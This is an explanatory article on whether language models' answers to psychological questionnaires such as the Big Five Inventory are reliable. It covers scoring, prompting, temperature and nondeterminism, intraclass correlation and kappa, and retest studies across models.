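# Are language models' answers to psychological questionnaires reliable measures? Repeatability, recognition of the test, and similarity to its reference descriptions

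## How a questionnaire is given to a language model and scored

A psychological questionnaire is a fixed list of statements or questions, with fixed answer options and a rule for turning the answers into scores. Psychologists wrote these questionnaires to measure how people differ in personality, values or mood. Since about 2022, researchers have also given them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and interpreted the scores as traits of the model. The practice has grown quickly. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models. A published questionnaire is called an *instrument*, each statement or question in it is an *item*, and one complete pass through it is a *run*.

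*AI Psychometrics* (Pellert, Lechner and colleagues, 2024) makes the usual case for giving psychological questionnaires to language models. Models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which carries the values and biases of the people who wrote it. Any that a model picks up may affect its output, for example when a company uses it to sort job applications. Questionnaires are made of language, and they yield numbers that can be compared with decades of human results. The paper uses the word "traits" only metaphorically, a caution that later users of the method do not always repeat.

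How useful the scores are depends on whether the answers repeat when the same model retakes the test, whether the model recognises the test and how anyone could find out, and what follows if a model can describe a test in terms close in meaning to the official description while sharing few of its words. *Open Models, Closed Minds?* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2024) found this kind of similarity for two well-known personality tests.

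### The Big Five Inventory

One of those two tests is the Big Five Inventory (BFI). The Big Five are broad dimensions of personality that psychologists derived from the words people use to describe themselves and others: extraversion (sociable, energetic), agreeableness (kind, trusting), conscientiousness (organised, reliable), neuroticism (tense, easily upset) and openness (curious, imaginative). *The Big-Five Trait Taxonomy* (John and Srivastava, 1999) includes the whole questionnaire and its scoring key. The BFI has 44 short phrases that complete the sentence "I see Myself as Someone Who...", and the respondent rates each from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly).

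Sixteen of the 44 items point away from their trait. Agreeing that one "is sometimes shy, inhibited" counts against extraversion, so the scorer subtracts the answer from 6 before using it. A 4 becomes 6 - 4 = 2, a 5 becomes 1, and a 3 stays where it is. Here are the eight extraversion items with a set of invented answers:

| Item | Answer | Scored as |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is talkative | 4 | 4 |
| 6. Is reserved (reverse-scored) | 4 | 2 |
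| 11. Is full of energy | 5 | 5 |
| 16. Generates a lot of enthusiasm | 4 | 4 |
| 21. Tends to be quiet (reverse-scored) | 2 | 4 |
| 26. Has an assertive personality | 3 | 3 |
| 31. Is sometimes shy, inhibited (reverse-scored) | 4 | 2 |
| 36. Is outgoing, sociable | 4 | 4 |

The scored values add up to 28, and their mean, 28 / 8 = 3.5, is the *scale score* for extraversion. Some users report the sum instead, as the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Big Five Inventory (BFI)* page does. Sums are awkward to compare across traits because extraversion has eight items and openness has ten.

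Questionnaires include reverse-scored items largely to reduce the effect of *acquiescence*, the tendency to agree with items whatever they say. If a respondent answered 4 to every item on the BFI, every trait would score 4.0 without reversal. With reversal, extraversion scores 3.25, because five items count as 4 and three as 2, and openness scores 3.6, because only two of its ten items are reversed. The BFI therefore corrects only partly for acquiescence, and corrects some traits more than others. A scale with equal numbers of both kinds of item would give this respondent the midpoint score of 3. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a pool of items written for models in which roughly half are reversed.

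The BFI gives repeatable scores in people. John and Srivastava report that scores from two sittings three months apart correlate at .85 on average. That figure comes from North American samples and may not hold for language models.

### The Myers-Briggs types

The other test, the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), sorts people into types, whereas the BFI places them along scales. Its publisher, the Myers-Briggs Company, lists four pairs of preferences: extraversion or introversion (E/I), sensing or intuition (S/N), thinking or feeling (T/F), and judging or perceiving (J/P). One letter from each pair gives a four-letter type, such as ENFJ, for a total of 16 types. *Humanizing LLMs* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of psychological tests for models, explains that each item is a forced choice between two options. The two tests overlap in content. John and Srivastava match feeling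 with agreeableness, judging with conscientiousness, and intuition with openness, but find no MBTI counterpart to neuroticism.

Types are a coarse measure of repeatability. A respondent who scores near the middle of a pair can change letter by changing a single answer, while one who scores far from the middle can change many answers and keep the same type.

The genuine MBTI is copyrighted and not free online, so researchers often use something else. La Cava and Tagarelli took their 60 "MBTI" questions from the website 16Personalities, with seven answer options running from "Agree" to "Disagree". The site's test gives results such as ENFJ, but it is not the MBTI. 16Personalities' *Our Framework* explains that the site borrows the Myers-Briggs letters for convenience, leaves out the Jungian theory behind them, and builds its scales by reworking the Big Five.

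### Putting the items to a model

To give a model a questionnaire, researchers write a *prompt*, a piece of text that the model continues. La Cava and Tagarelli's BFI prompt explicitly tells the model that it is "participating in a personality traits assessment", lists the five answer options, asks it to choose "without overthinking", gives one item, and asks for no further comment. Other prompts restrict the form of the answer more tightly. *The Narcissus Hypothesis* (2025) reproduces a template that permits only the numbers 1 to 5. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) accepts only the exact wording of an answer option, and uses a second version of each prompt with the options in reverse order.

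The researcher must next choose whether to send the items one by one or all together. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) gives the BFI as a single block of 44 items. This takes only one request and resembles what a person sees, but each answer becomes part of the text from which the model generates the next, so the answer to item 30 can depend on the previous 29. Models can also leave many items in a long block unanswered. For *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025), the researchers sent a DeepSeek model 120 items in one request and got about 50 answers back. ChatGPT returned at most 101, so they sent the items in six groups of 20 instead.

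Like Plisiecki and colleagues, La Cava and Tagarelli sent each item separately, but they also shuffled the order. Sending items separately is more expensive because one BFI run becomes 44 requests. The 3,600 BFI runs in which La Cava and Tagarelli assigned models a personality therefore took 158,400 requests. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) avoided repeated runs of its most demanding set-ups with a 300-item questionnaire because of the expense. Some instruments also can't be given as isolated items. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) covers 30 measures of risk-taking, six of which need a record of earlier answers because later questions depend on them.

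Researchers also choose the model's *context*, meaning all the text it receives when it answers. The context includes everything so far in a continuing conversation, but only the new prompt in a fresh one, unless the software around the model stores earlier answers and includes them. If a researcher runs the BFI twice in one conversation, the model can copy its first set of answers, so perfect agreement would not show that it would answer the same way without seeing them. Psychologists wait weeks or months between sittings partly so that people forget their answers. With a model, researchers can remove the earlier answers immediately by starting a fresh conversation.

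### Temperature

A model can give different answers to an identical prompt, even in a fresh context. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the draw is. At temperature 1 the software uses the probabilities unchanged. At another temperature t it raises each probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results to add up to 1. Temperatures below 1 therefore make the most likely token even more likely.

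Suppose that for one item the probabilities of answering 1 to 5 are .01, .04, .10, .60 and .25. At temperature 1, the model answers 4 in 60% of runs, and two runs agree on this item only 43% of the time (the sum of the squared probabilities). At 0.7, the share of 4s rises to 72% and agreement to 57%. At 0.01, the answer is almost always 4. Lowering the temperature makes the answers more repeatable without changing the model, so thirty identical runs at a temperature near zero provide little more information than one.

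Studies use different temperatures. La Cava and Tagarelli used 0.01 and 0.7, while Plisiecki and colleagues deliberately kept the default of 1.0. They reasoned that random noise would weaken the correlations they were looking for, making any they found more credible. Sometimes researchers can't choose the temperature. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user who requested 0.1 got an error message stating that the model supported only the default of 1.

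Where the model's probabilities are accessible, researchers can use them directly instead of sampling an answer. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) reads the probabilities of the five ratings, flips them for reverse-scored items, and takes the log-odds of agreement (4 or 5) against disagreement (1 or 2), leaving out the midpoint. In the example above, that is ln(.85 / .05), or about 2.8. This removes sampling noise and shows how close the model was to giving a different answer, which a single "4" does not show.

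### Refusals and missing answers

Models sometimes decline to answer, or reply with a paragraph about being an AI and having no moods. Plisiecki and colleagues used software that looked for a number within the permitted range, and they treated anything else as missing. They also prepared an alternative prompt in case there were too many refusals. It asked each model to answer as itself, in terms of "functional analogs" of human experiences. They did not need it for that purpose and instead used it to check whether their results held up with a different prompt.

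Missing answers are rarely a random subset. If a model refuses "Is depressed, blue" but answers the other seven neuroticism items, the average of those seven measures something slightly different from the full scale, so it is not quite comparable with another model's eight-item score. A prompt that allows only a digit will usually produce one, but the digit doesn't show whether the model would otherwise have objected to the question.

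All these choices can change the scores, so a result means little without a record of them. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) asks researchers to report the model, its version, the date, the temperature and other settings, the exact prompts and the raw outputs. The date matters because companies can update a model without announcing it.

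### True scores and error

The standard way to think about repeatability comes from classical test theory, which treats any score as the sum of two parts:

observed score = true score + error

The true score is the average that a respondent would get over endlessly many runs under the same conditions. The error is the amount by which one particular run misses that average, so over many runs it averages out to zero. Across a group of respondents the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) splits in the same way, provided the errors are unrelated to the true scores:

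variance of observed scores = variance of true scores + variance of errors

*Reliability* is the share of the observed variance that comes from differences in true scores. If the extraversion scores of a group of models have an observed variance of 0.25, and 0.05 of that is noise between runs, the reliability is 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.80.

Reliability therefore depends on how much the respondents differ as well as on the noise. In a more uniform group of models, with a true variance of only 0.05 and the same noise, reliability drops to 0.05 / 0.10 = .50, even though each model is as consistent as before. Such a group is plausible, since Pellert and colleagues found the Big Five profiles of their six English-language models surprisingly similar. Repeated runs of a single model can't yield a reliability in this sense, because they estimate the error variance but not the variance between models.

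*Validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended trait. A perfectly reliable instrument can still give the wrong value. For example, if a bathroom scale always reads 3 kg too heavy, someone who weighs 70 kg sees 73 kg every time. In classical test theory, the true score is 73 and the error is zero, because "true score" means only the average reading the instrument would give.

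The harm from the 3 kg error depends on how the scale is used. The scale still ranks people correctly and registers a lost kilogram, but its readings can't be accurately compared with those from another scale. Likewise, if every model shifted its answers by the same amount in a flattering direction, comparisons among models would still be valid, but not comparisons with human averages. A shift that differs from model to model is worse. Those differences repeat from run to run, so they count as true-score variance and can raise reliability even though the scores measure the trait less well.

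Running the questionnaire more times will not reveal a fault of this kind. Lin lists the evidence that could: whether the items cover the trait, how the respondent arrives at its answers, whether the items group together as intended, how scores relate to other measures, and what consequences follow from using the scores. Psychologists have collected such evidence for the BFI in people, but it has to be collected again for a language model.

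## Test-retest stability and how to calculate it

A single run doesn't show how much the score might change on the next one. *Test-retest stability* is the agreement between scores when the same instrument is given again under the same conditions. A language model can be retested a minute later, months later or after an update, and these repetitions test different things.

### Another sample, another month, another version

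The simplest way to repeat a run is to take another sample by sending the same prompts to the same model in fresh conversations, usually on the same day. Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, had models grade medical students' writing five times in a row, which took one or two hours per set-up. The model itself is unlikely to change in that time. At temperatures above 0, disagreement between such runs is therefore almost entirely *sampling noise*, the randomness in how the software picks each token.

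For psychologists, a retest means bringing the same people back after a week or more and expecting those who scored high the first time to score high again, as *Designing and evaluating tasks to measure individual differences in experimental psychology* explains. By then people's moods and circumstances have changed. *Test-retest reliability of the HEXACO-100*, which is about a 100-item personality questionnaire, favours a gap of about two weeks, because over many months real changes in personality get mixed up with measurement error.

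None of this happens to a model between two samples on one afternoon. Milano and Marocco (2026), in *Beyond Persona Prompting*, therefore avoid the term "test-retest" and use "generative stability" instead. They created 500 simulated respondents, kept each one's personality settings fixed, and drew two sets of answers at temperature 1. Scale scores from the two sets correlated at .63 on average for one questionnaire and .69 for the other, and both language models they tested had the same averages. Short personality questionnaires give similar figures in people, but Milano and Marocco warn against reading much into this, because the human figures include the effects of time and theirs depend on the temperature.

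Waiting longer between tests doesn't necessarily make the retest more informative. A trained model consists of a fixed set of numbers, its *weights*. If a researcher downloads a model and retests it a year later on the same software and hardware, the result is the same kind of sample as one taken a minute after the first test.

If a company hosts the model, differences between runs may also come from the company's service, since the company may have changed the hardware, the surrounding software or the model itself. Lin considers unannounced updates the greatest threat to reproducibility and advises researchers to request an exact version, such as gpt-4-0125-preview, through the programming interface (API). Chat websites rarely allow this, and they may add stored memories or custom instructions to the prompt.

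To measure drift in a hosted model, a researcher needs to know how closely its answers agree on the same day and how closely they agree several months apart. Only the extra disagreement over the longer interval suggests drift. Changing one thing at a time also helps. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models one set of instructions in April 2026 and a reworded set in late June. They acknowledge that any differences may come partly from changes to the hosted models.

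Lin treats stability across versions, tested by rerunning the questionnaire after an announced update, as a separate kind of evidence. If the new version scores higher on extraversion, the questionnaire may have measured both versions accurately, because the update may have changed the model's true score. Such a run can show whether the scores published for the old version still describe the new one.

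### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers

At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token, so identical prompts should produce identical answers. Stadler and colleagues used this setting for all four of their models, but the grades still varied between runs.

Much of this variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision and round after every step, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the last digit of the sum. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A model performs an enormous number of such additions to compute its token probabilities.

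Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the order of the additions can depend on the size of the batch. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) cites an explanation by He and collaborators at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company: the calculation may be perfectly repeatable for any given batch, but the same request is processed in a different batch each time. If two answers are almost equally probable, a difference in the last digit can decide which one is chosen. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) gives this as the reason one prompt can produce different text when run alone than when run in a batch.

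Sending requests one at a time removes the batch effect, but outputs can still vary. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) used this method and got different outputs at temperature 0, depending on whether the software reused saved calculations for the opening of a prompt. Such reuse could easily occur with questionnaires, because every item follows the same instructions. Developers can write software whose results don't depend on the batch, but it is slower. In one test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed batch-independent results cut the speed of a batch of 11 by more than half.

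On a questionnaire, rounding matters mainly when the top answers are almost equally probable. If a model gives the answer 4 a probability of .60 and 5 a probability of .25, an error in the last digit will not make 5 the more probable answer. If 3 and 4 both have a probability of .41, such an error could put either one ahead. Above temperature 0, the probabilities also vary slightly from run to run. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that this variation matters for probabilities between .2 and .8 and is negligible near 0 or 1.

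Even perfect repeatability at temperature 0 would be of limited use. Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* that answers to repeated items would then match by construction, making it impossible to estimate how noisy an item is, so they sampled at temperature 1.0. Some research software can also make answers look perfectly repeatable, because it stores a reply and returns it whenever it receives an identical prompt. Lin advises researchers to switch this off or add a unique identifier to each prompt.

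### Exact agreement and the standard deviation

For single answers, the simplest measure is *exact agreement*, the share of items that receive the same answer in both runs. A model that repeats its answer on 33 of the 44 BFI items has an exact agreement of 75%. With more than two runs, the researcher averages exact agreement over all pairs of runs.

The percentage of identical answers is easy to understand, but a change from 4 to 5 counts as much as a change from 1 to 5. The percentage also depends on the number of options, since completely random answers agree half the time with two options and a fifth of the time with five.

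The natural measure for scale scores is the *standard deviation* across runs. Suppose a model's extraversion scores in five runs are 3.25, 3.375, 3.5, 3.625 and 3.75. Their mean is 3.5, and the squared distances from it add up to 0.156. Dividing by 4 (one fewer than the number of runs) gives a variance of 0.039. The standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.20 points on the five-point scale.

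The standard deviation also helps to decide how many runs are enough. Lin mentions 5 to 100 runs, or a stopping rule such as continuing until the 95% confidence interval for the mean is no wider than ±0.2. The five runs above give ±0.25. Two more would narrow it to about ±0.18 if the standard deviation stayed the same.

Whether the instrument is precise enough to tell models apart depends on how large its standard deviation is relative to the differences between models. A standard deviation of 0.20 is small if models typically differ by two points, but large if they differ by a tenth of a point.

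### Pearson correlation and the intraclass correlation

Correlations bring in those differences. The *Pearson correlation*, r, shows how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line:

r = covariance of the two runs / (standard deviation of run 1 × standard deviation of run 2)

The covariance is large when models that score above average in one run also do so in the other. An r of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, and an r of 0 means they have no linear relationship. Here are invented openness scores for three models, with a last column that adds 0.5 to every score in run 2.

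| Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 2 shifted by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| B | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| C | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.8 |

Run 1 correlates at .92 with both run 2 and the shifted version, even though every model in the shifted version scores well above its first result. The correlation does not detect this systematic error. For this reason, *A critical analysis of test-retest reliability in instrument validation studies*, a review of questionnaires for cancer patients, considers Pearson correlation inadequate for retests and prefers the *intraclass correlation* (ICC).

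In its basic form the ICC is the same ratio as reliability in classical test theory:

ICC = variance between models / (variance between models + variance within models)

We can estimate the ICC from the two original runs. Each model's two scores differ by 0.2, which gives a within-model variance of 0.02. The three models' averages are 3.1, 3.5 and 4.2, and their variance is 0.31. Part of that is noise, because averages of two noisy scores would differ a little even if the models were identical. Subtracting the noise (0.02 / 2 = 0.01) leaves a between-model variance of 0.30, so the ICC is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.02) = .94.

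Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating three versions of the ICC: the basic one, ICC(1,1); one for absolute agreement, ICC(2,1), which falls if the runs differ by a constant amount; and one for consistency, ICC(3,1), which is unaffected by such a difference. If the three values are roughly equal, there is no systematic shift between runs. In the example, all three are between .92 and .94 for the original runs. With the shifted scores, consistency stays at .92 and absolute agreement drops to .62.

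A published "ICC" is therefore ambiguous unless its version is stated. Qin, Nelson and colleagues (2018) found no consensus on which version to use for retests (*Assessing test–retest reliability of patient-reported outcome measures using intraclass correlation coefficients*).

Another choice is whether the coefficient describes one run or the average of several. Averaging cancels noise, so the second figure is always higher when there is any noise to cancel (and the ICC is above zero). For m runs it is:

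ICC of the average = m × ICC / (1 + (m - 1) × ICC)

*PTCBENCH* (2026), a test of how stable models' personality scores are, reports an ICC of .67 for a single run of GPT-4o-mini and .91 for the averaged assessments. The formula gives the same increase when five runs are averaged. *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* (2026) recommends the single-run figure as the realistic one for systems that run the model only once.

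### Correlation across items or across models

A correlation needs many pairs of numbers, and studies differ in what each pair represents. In the openness example, each pair comes from one model, so a high correlation means that the models stay in roughly the same order.

Other studies calculate the correlation within one model, pairing its answers to each item from two runs. A high value then means that the model keeps agreeing with the same statements and disagreeing with the rest. This is much easier to achieve, because almost any chatbot will agree that it "is considerate and kind to almost everyone" and deny that it "starts quarrels with others", run after run. Ten models could each reach .95 across items while giving practically identical answers, and the questionnaire would then be useless for telling them apart.

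Shao and colleagues' retest correlations and ICCs are of this within-model kind. They tested separately whether the answers distinguish models, by having a program try to identify which model had produced a set of answers.

The pairs can also belong to simulated people. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) had models answer survey questions on behalf of 340 respondents, ten times each. The single-run ICCs for two of the questions were .60 and .77 for GPT-5.4-mini, and about .97 or higher for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. These ICCs measure how consistently a model's answers vary with the person it simulates, not how steady its answers are when it answers as itself.

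### When there is little variation to measure

Like any measure of reliability, the ICC falls when the models' scores are similar, even if each model's scores vary little between runs. If the within-model variance is 0.05 (a standard deviation of 0.22 points between runs), a between-model variance of 0.25 gives an ICC of 0.25 / 0.30 = .83, while a between-model variance of 0.02 gives 0.02 / 0.07 = .29.

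Psychologists call this the reliability paradox, a name from *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017). *Reliability and statistical power* describes a standard example, the Stroop task, in which people are slower to name the ink colour of the word "red" when the ink is blue. The effect is easy to reproduce even in small samples, but a person's score on it often has low test-retest reliability. One reason, according to *Test-retest reliability for common tasks in vision science*, is that an effect shows up most dependably when its size varies little between people, and small differences between people are hard to measure. Similarly, the finding that current chatbots describe themselves as agreeable could be very dependable while the ranking of chatbots by agreeableness is mostly noise.

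In the extreme case, a model answers 4 to every BFI item in every run. Its exact agreement is 100% and its standard deviation is 0, but its correlation across items is undefined because the answers don't vary within either run, so the formula divides zero by zero.

Almost-constant answers are a worse problem than constant ones because the correlation can be calculated but is misleading. Suppose a model gives the same answer to every item except one, which it answers with a 5, and that item differs between two runs. The runs agree on 42 of 44 items, or 95%, but r is -.02, so a reader who saw only the correlation would think the answers were random.

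Reverse-scoring can change the correlation. If the researcher reverses the 16 reverse-scored items before correlating, a model that always answers 4 has 28 scores of 4 and 16 scores of 2 in both runs, so r is exactly 1, even though all of the variation comes from the scoring key. Researchers who report correlations across items should therefore state whether they used raw or reversed answers, and also report the exact agreement.

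### When the coefficients disagree

The grading study by Stadler and colleagues shows how much two coefficients can differ on real data. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and the small Mistral 7B each graded 122 summaries of patient cases on six criteria, two scored 0 or 1 and four scored 0, 1 or 2. The researchers ran each model five times with each of four prompt styles.

Besides the ICC they calculated *Fleiss' kappa*, which measures exact agreement beyond what chance would produce:

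kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how common each answer is. If runs agree on 80% of grades and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is .30 / .50 = .60. The ICC was at least .88 for every combination, while kappa ranged from .32 to 1.00:

| Model and prompt | ICC | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, instructions only | 1.00 | 1.00 |
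| Mistral Large, instructions only | .92 | .66 |
| GPT-4o, instructions only | .92 | .59 |
| Mistral 7B, instructions only | .88 | .32 |

On the ICC, Mistral 7B looks nearly as dependable as GPT-4o. On kappa it looks poor.

Much of the gap arises because the ICCs are for the mean of five runs, whereas kappa compares individual runs. By the averaging formula, Mistral 7B's ICC of .88 corresponds to about .59 for a single run, and GPT-4o's .92 to about .70. Some of the remaining gap probably arises because kappa treats all disagreements equally, so a 1 against a 2 counts as much as a 0 against a 2, whereas larger differences lower the ICC more.

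Stadler and colleagues also suggest that the models' grades may be systematically offset from those of human experts. That can't explain the gap, because a constant offset would be present in all five runs and leave the agreement between runs unchanged.

Kappa can also be misleading when answers hardly vary, so it isn't simply a stricter and better choice. For the model that gives 4s and a single stray 5, chance agreement is already 96%, so kappa is -.02, the same as the correlation. Stadler and colleagues chose a different coefficient for their comparison with human experts partly because kappa-type measures have this weakness.

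### Why scales are steadier than items

Scale scores repeat much better than single answers because the random variation in each answer partly cancels out over many items, while whatever the items have in common adds up.

The size of the effect depends on three quantities. Let k be the number of items, r the correlation between an item and the same item in the second run, and c the average correlation between different items of the scale. All the correlations are across models. If every item has a variance of 1, the variance of the total score is k + k(k - 1)c. The covariance between the totals from the two runs has k terms in which an item meets itself, each equal to r, and k(k - 1) terms in which it meets a different item. If different items correlate as strongly across runs as within one, each of those equals c. Dividing the covariance by the variance and cancelling k gives:

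scale retest correlation = (r + (k - 1)c) / (1 + (k - 1)c)

A realistic value for r is .56, the average for single items when Plisiecki and colleagues retested 41 models after eight months. Their questionnaire has two scales of 24 items each. The value of c follows from *Cronbach's alpha*, the usual measure of internal consistency, which for items of equal variance is:

alpha = kc / (1 + (k - 1)c)

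The original-wording versions of the two scales have alphas of .94 and .87, which correspond to c = .395 and c = .218. With those values, the formula predicts the following retest correlations:

| Number of items | c = .395 | c = .218 | c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .56 | .56 | .56 |
| 8 | .88 | .83 | .56 |
| 24 | .96 | .93 | .56 |

Adding items improves repeatability only if the items are related. With c = 0, a 24-item scale repeats no better than one item. The predictions for 24 items are higher than the alphas of .94 and .87. A model may have a stable reaction to the wording of one item. In a retest that reaction repeats and counts towards agreement, but in alpha it counts as error because the other items don't share it.

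Single items are noisy in people as well as in models. *Test-retest reliability of the HEXACO-100* cites median retest correlations of .63 to .70 for single items, over gaps of one day to four weeks.

The earlier study of 50 models by Plisiecki and colleagues shows the same contrast between items and averages within one round of data collection. Three items appeared twice with identical prompts, and the two answers matched exactly in 70.5% of cases and correlated at .55. Another 35 items appeared in more than one questionnaire, and the models' averages across the whole set correlated at .915 between the two occasions. A researcher with data like these could reasonably rank models by the average, but shouldn't quote a model's answer to one item as settled.

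The formula applies whatever makes the items vary together. In the 24-item scales, only four items are reverse-scored, so if some models tend to agree with everything and others don't, that difference raises c and with it the scale's retest correlation.

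## What repeated runs have found

Early studies of chatbots' personalities mostly ran each questionnaire once. A few repeated it and reported small standard deviations but did not calculate a retest coefficient. Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2024) calculated one for seven models in *Personality testing of large language models*.

### Seven models, five days apart

The researchers gave GPT-3 a set of questionnaires on 9 December 2022 and again on 14 December. In June 2024 they repeated this, also five days apart, with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini, Llama 3 and Mixtral. The set had 21 scales in total and included the BFI-2 (a 60-item successor to the BFI), the HEXACO-100, and shorter questionnaires about dark traits, self-consciousness, impression management and political views. The researchers told every model to pretend to be human. They left each platform on its default settings, so the models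 may have run at different temperatures.

For each scale, the study compared each model's answers to the items on the two days, using the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) and a weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement. Llama 3 reached at least fair agreement on 17 of the 21 scales, GPT-4 on only six and Gemini on five. On seven scales, GPT-4's answers on the two days agreed less than expected by chance.

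These coefficients describe answers to individual items, and the scale scores often behaved differently. The paper lists the standard deviation of each score over the two days. For two values, this is the difference divided by √2, so the size of each change can be calculated. GPT-4 scored 3.67 on BFI-2 conscientiousness both times, even though the ICC of its answers to the 12 items was 0. Some of its answers must have gone up and others down by the same total. Gemini's single-run ICC for conscientiousness was .91, yet its score changed by 0.75 points. This can happen when a model agrees and disagrees with the same statements on both days but does so more strongly on one day.

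Most BFI-2 scores were fairly steady. Of the 35 scores (five traits for each of seven models), seven did not change and another 12 changed by no more than 0.17 points. Some scores on the other questionnaires changed by much more. GPT-4 scored 0 out of 21 for public self-consciousness on one day and 13 on the other, and Mixtral's narcissism score changed by nearly 1.8 points on a five-point scale.

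Averaging over items doesn't cancel a shift that affects the whole scale, and the prompt may have encouraged such shifts. The prompt didn't specify which human to play, so a model could have played a confident person on the Monday and an anxious one on the Saturday. Bodroža and colleagues offer another explanation for the poorer results on the HEXACO-100. Many of its items describe specific experiences, such as cleaning one's home, and a model has to improvise more to answer them.

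### Personality types at two temperatures

La Cava and Tagarelli tested the effect of temperature by giving 12 open models the 16Personalities questions repeatedly at temperatures of 0.01 and 0.7. At 0.01, most models each got the same type on every run. That type was usually ENFJ, but Mixtral got INFJ, Mistral ESFJ and Vicuna ENTJ.

At 0.7, Falcon went from two types to 12. Three varying letters can produce only eight types, so all four of Falcon's letters must have changed between runs. Its answers may still have varied only a little, if it scored near the middle of every pair. Vicuna and SOLAR also spread across more types, though less than Falcon did, and Mixtral became ENFJ about 30% of the time. The Llama models, Gemma and Phi3 remained ENFJ throughout.

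The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 kept the same Myers-Briggs type at the higher temperature, but its average neuroticism on the BFI rose by 27%, from 1.5 to about 1.9. Neuroticism, which has no Myers-Briggs counterpart, was generally the trait most sensitive to temperature, with changes ranging from a 16% fall for the larger Llama 2 to a 35% rise for Vicuna. These percentages compare averages over many runs, so they show that temperature can change a model's typical score, but not how much the score varies from one run to the next.

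### The same item twice

Some items happened to appear twice in the 50-model study by Plisiecki and colleagues, so it shows more directly how repeatable single answers are. The two answers matched in 70.5% of pairs and correlated at .55.

Those figures come from only three items, all from anxiety questionnaires with four answer options. With 139 usable pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the match rate is about 63% to 78%, even if every pair is treated as independent. But the archive also contains two questionnaires that largely duplicate others. Plisiecki and colleagues used these in their later study to check the correlation on 51 items and found nearly the same average, .53. The combined scores from the two duplicated sets correlated at .91 and .80.

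The correlation of .915 for the 35-item average is therefore in line with other results. The models kept roughly the same order even though the items appeared in different questionnaires, each with its own instructions, so the correlation may slightly understate repeatability.

### Forty-one models, eight months later

In July 2026, Plisiecki and colleagues retested 41 of the 50 models, again at temperature 1.0 with one answer per item and a fresh context each time. The other nine were no longer available. They compared the answers to 58 items with those from the original study, about eight months earlier. The correlation for single items averaged .56, with the middle 80% of items between .39 and .76. Scores on the two 24-item scales, one about distress and loss of control and the other about warmth and meaning, both correlated at .93 with the original scores. With 41 models, the 95% confidence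 interval for a correlation of .93 is roughly .87 to .96.

This is the best evidence so far that a questionnaire can place language models in a repeatable order, and it covers many models from many companies. But it is a Pearson correlation, so it doesn't show that the scores themselves stayed the same.

At least one of the retested models can't have had eight months between tests. The version number of Mistral Small 2603 refers to March 2026, so its first test came at most about four months before the second. The names of a few other models also suggest a gap of less than eight months.

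Plisiecki and colleagues conclude that time added essentially no noise beyond ordinary response noise, since .56 is no lower than the .53 for items repeated within the original data. But the two figures come from different items. The July run also repeated two items, each in three wordings, and the six correlations between identical repeats average .69. This is higher than .56, which could mean that the models drifted, but two items are too few to show it. The scale scores give less reason to suspect drift, because their correlation over the interval is about as high as the scales' internal consistency within the July run (.94 and .87).

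### Tests that ask for judgements

Two other studies report even higher coefficients, but in both, models judged others instead of describing themselves. In *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models*, Tian (2026) had seven open-weight models rate "a human" and "an AI system" from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, such as creativity and trustworthiness. In June 2026, six of the models answered each of 128 prompts eight times at temperature 0.7, and the seventh answered each five times.

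The median model gave the same usable answer every time for 71% of prompts. ICCs for a single answer ranged from .53 for Phi-4-mini to .96 for Qwen3-Next, with a median of .93. These figures exclude replies without a usable rating, which made up 13.7% of all replies and almost half of Mixtral's. Nearly all of the excluded replies had reached the 12-token limit.

By September the hosting service had withdrawn all seven models. Their weights are public, so Tian downloaded the same versions and ran them on different software and hardware. The average differences between human and AI ratings on the eight qualities correlated at .98 with those from June. Across the 56 combinations of model and quality, the correlation was .93. Tian could not have rerun closed models after their withdrawal.

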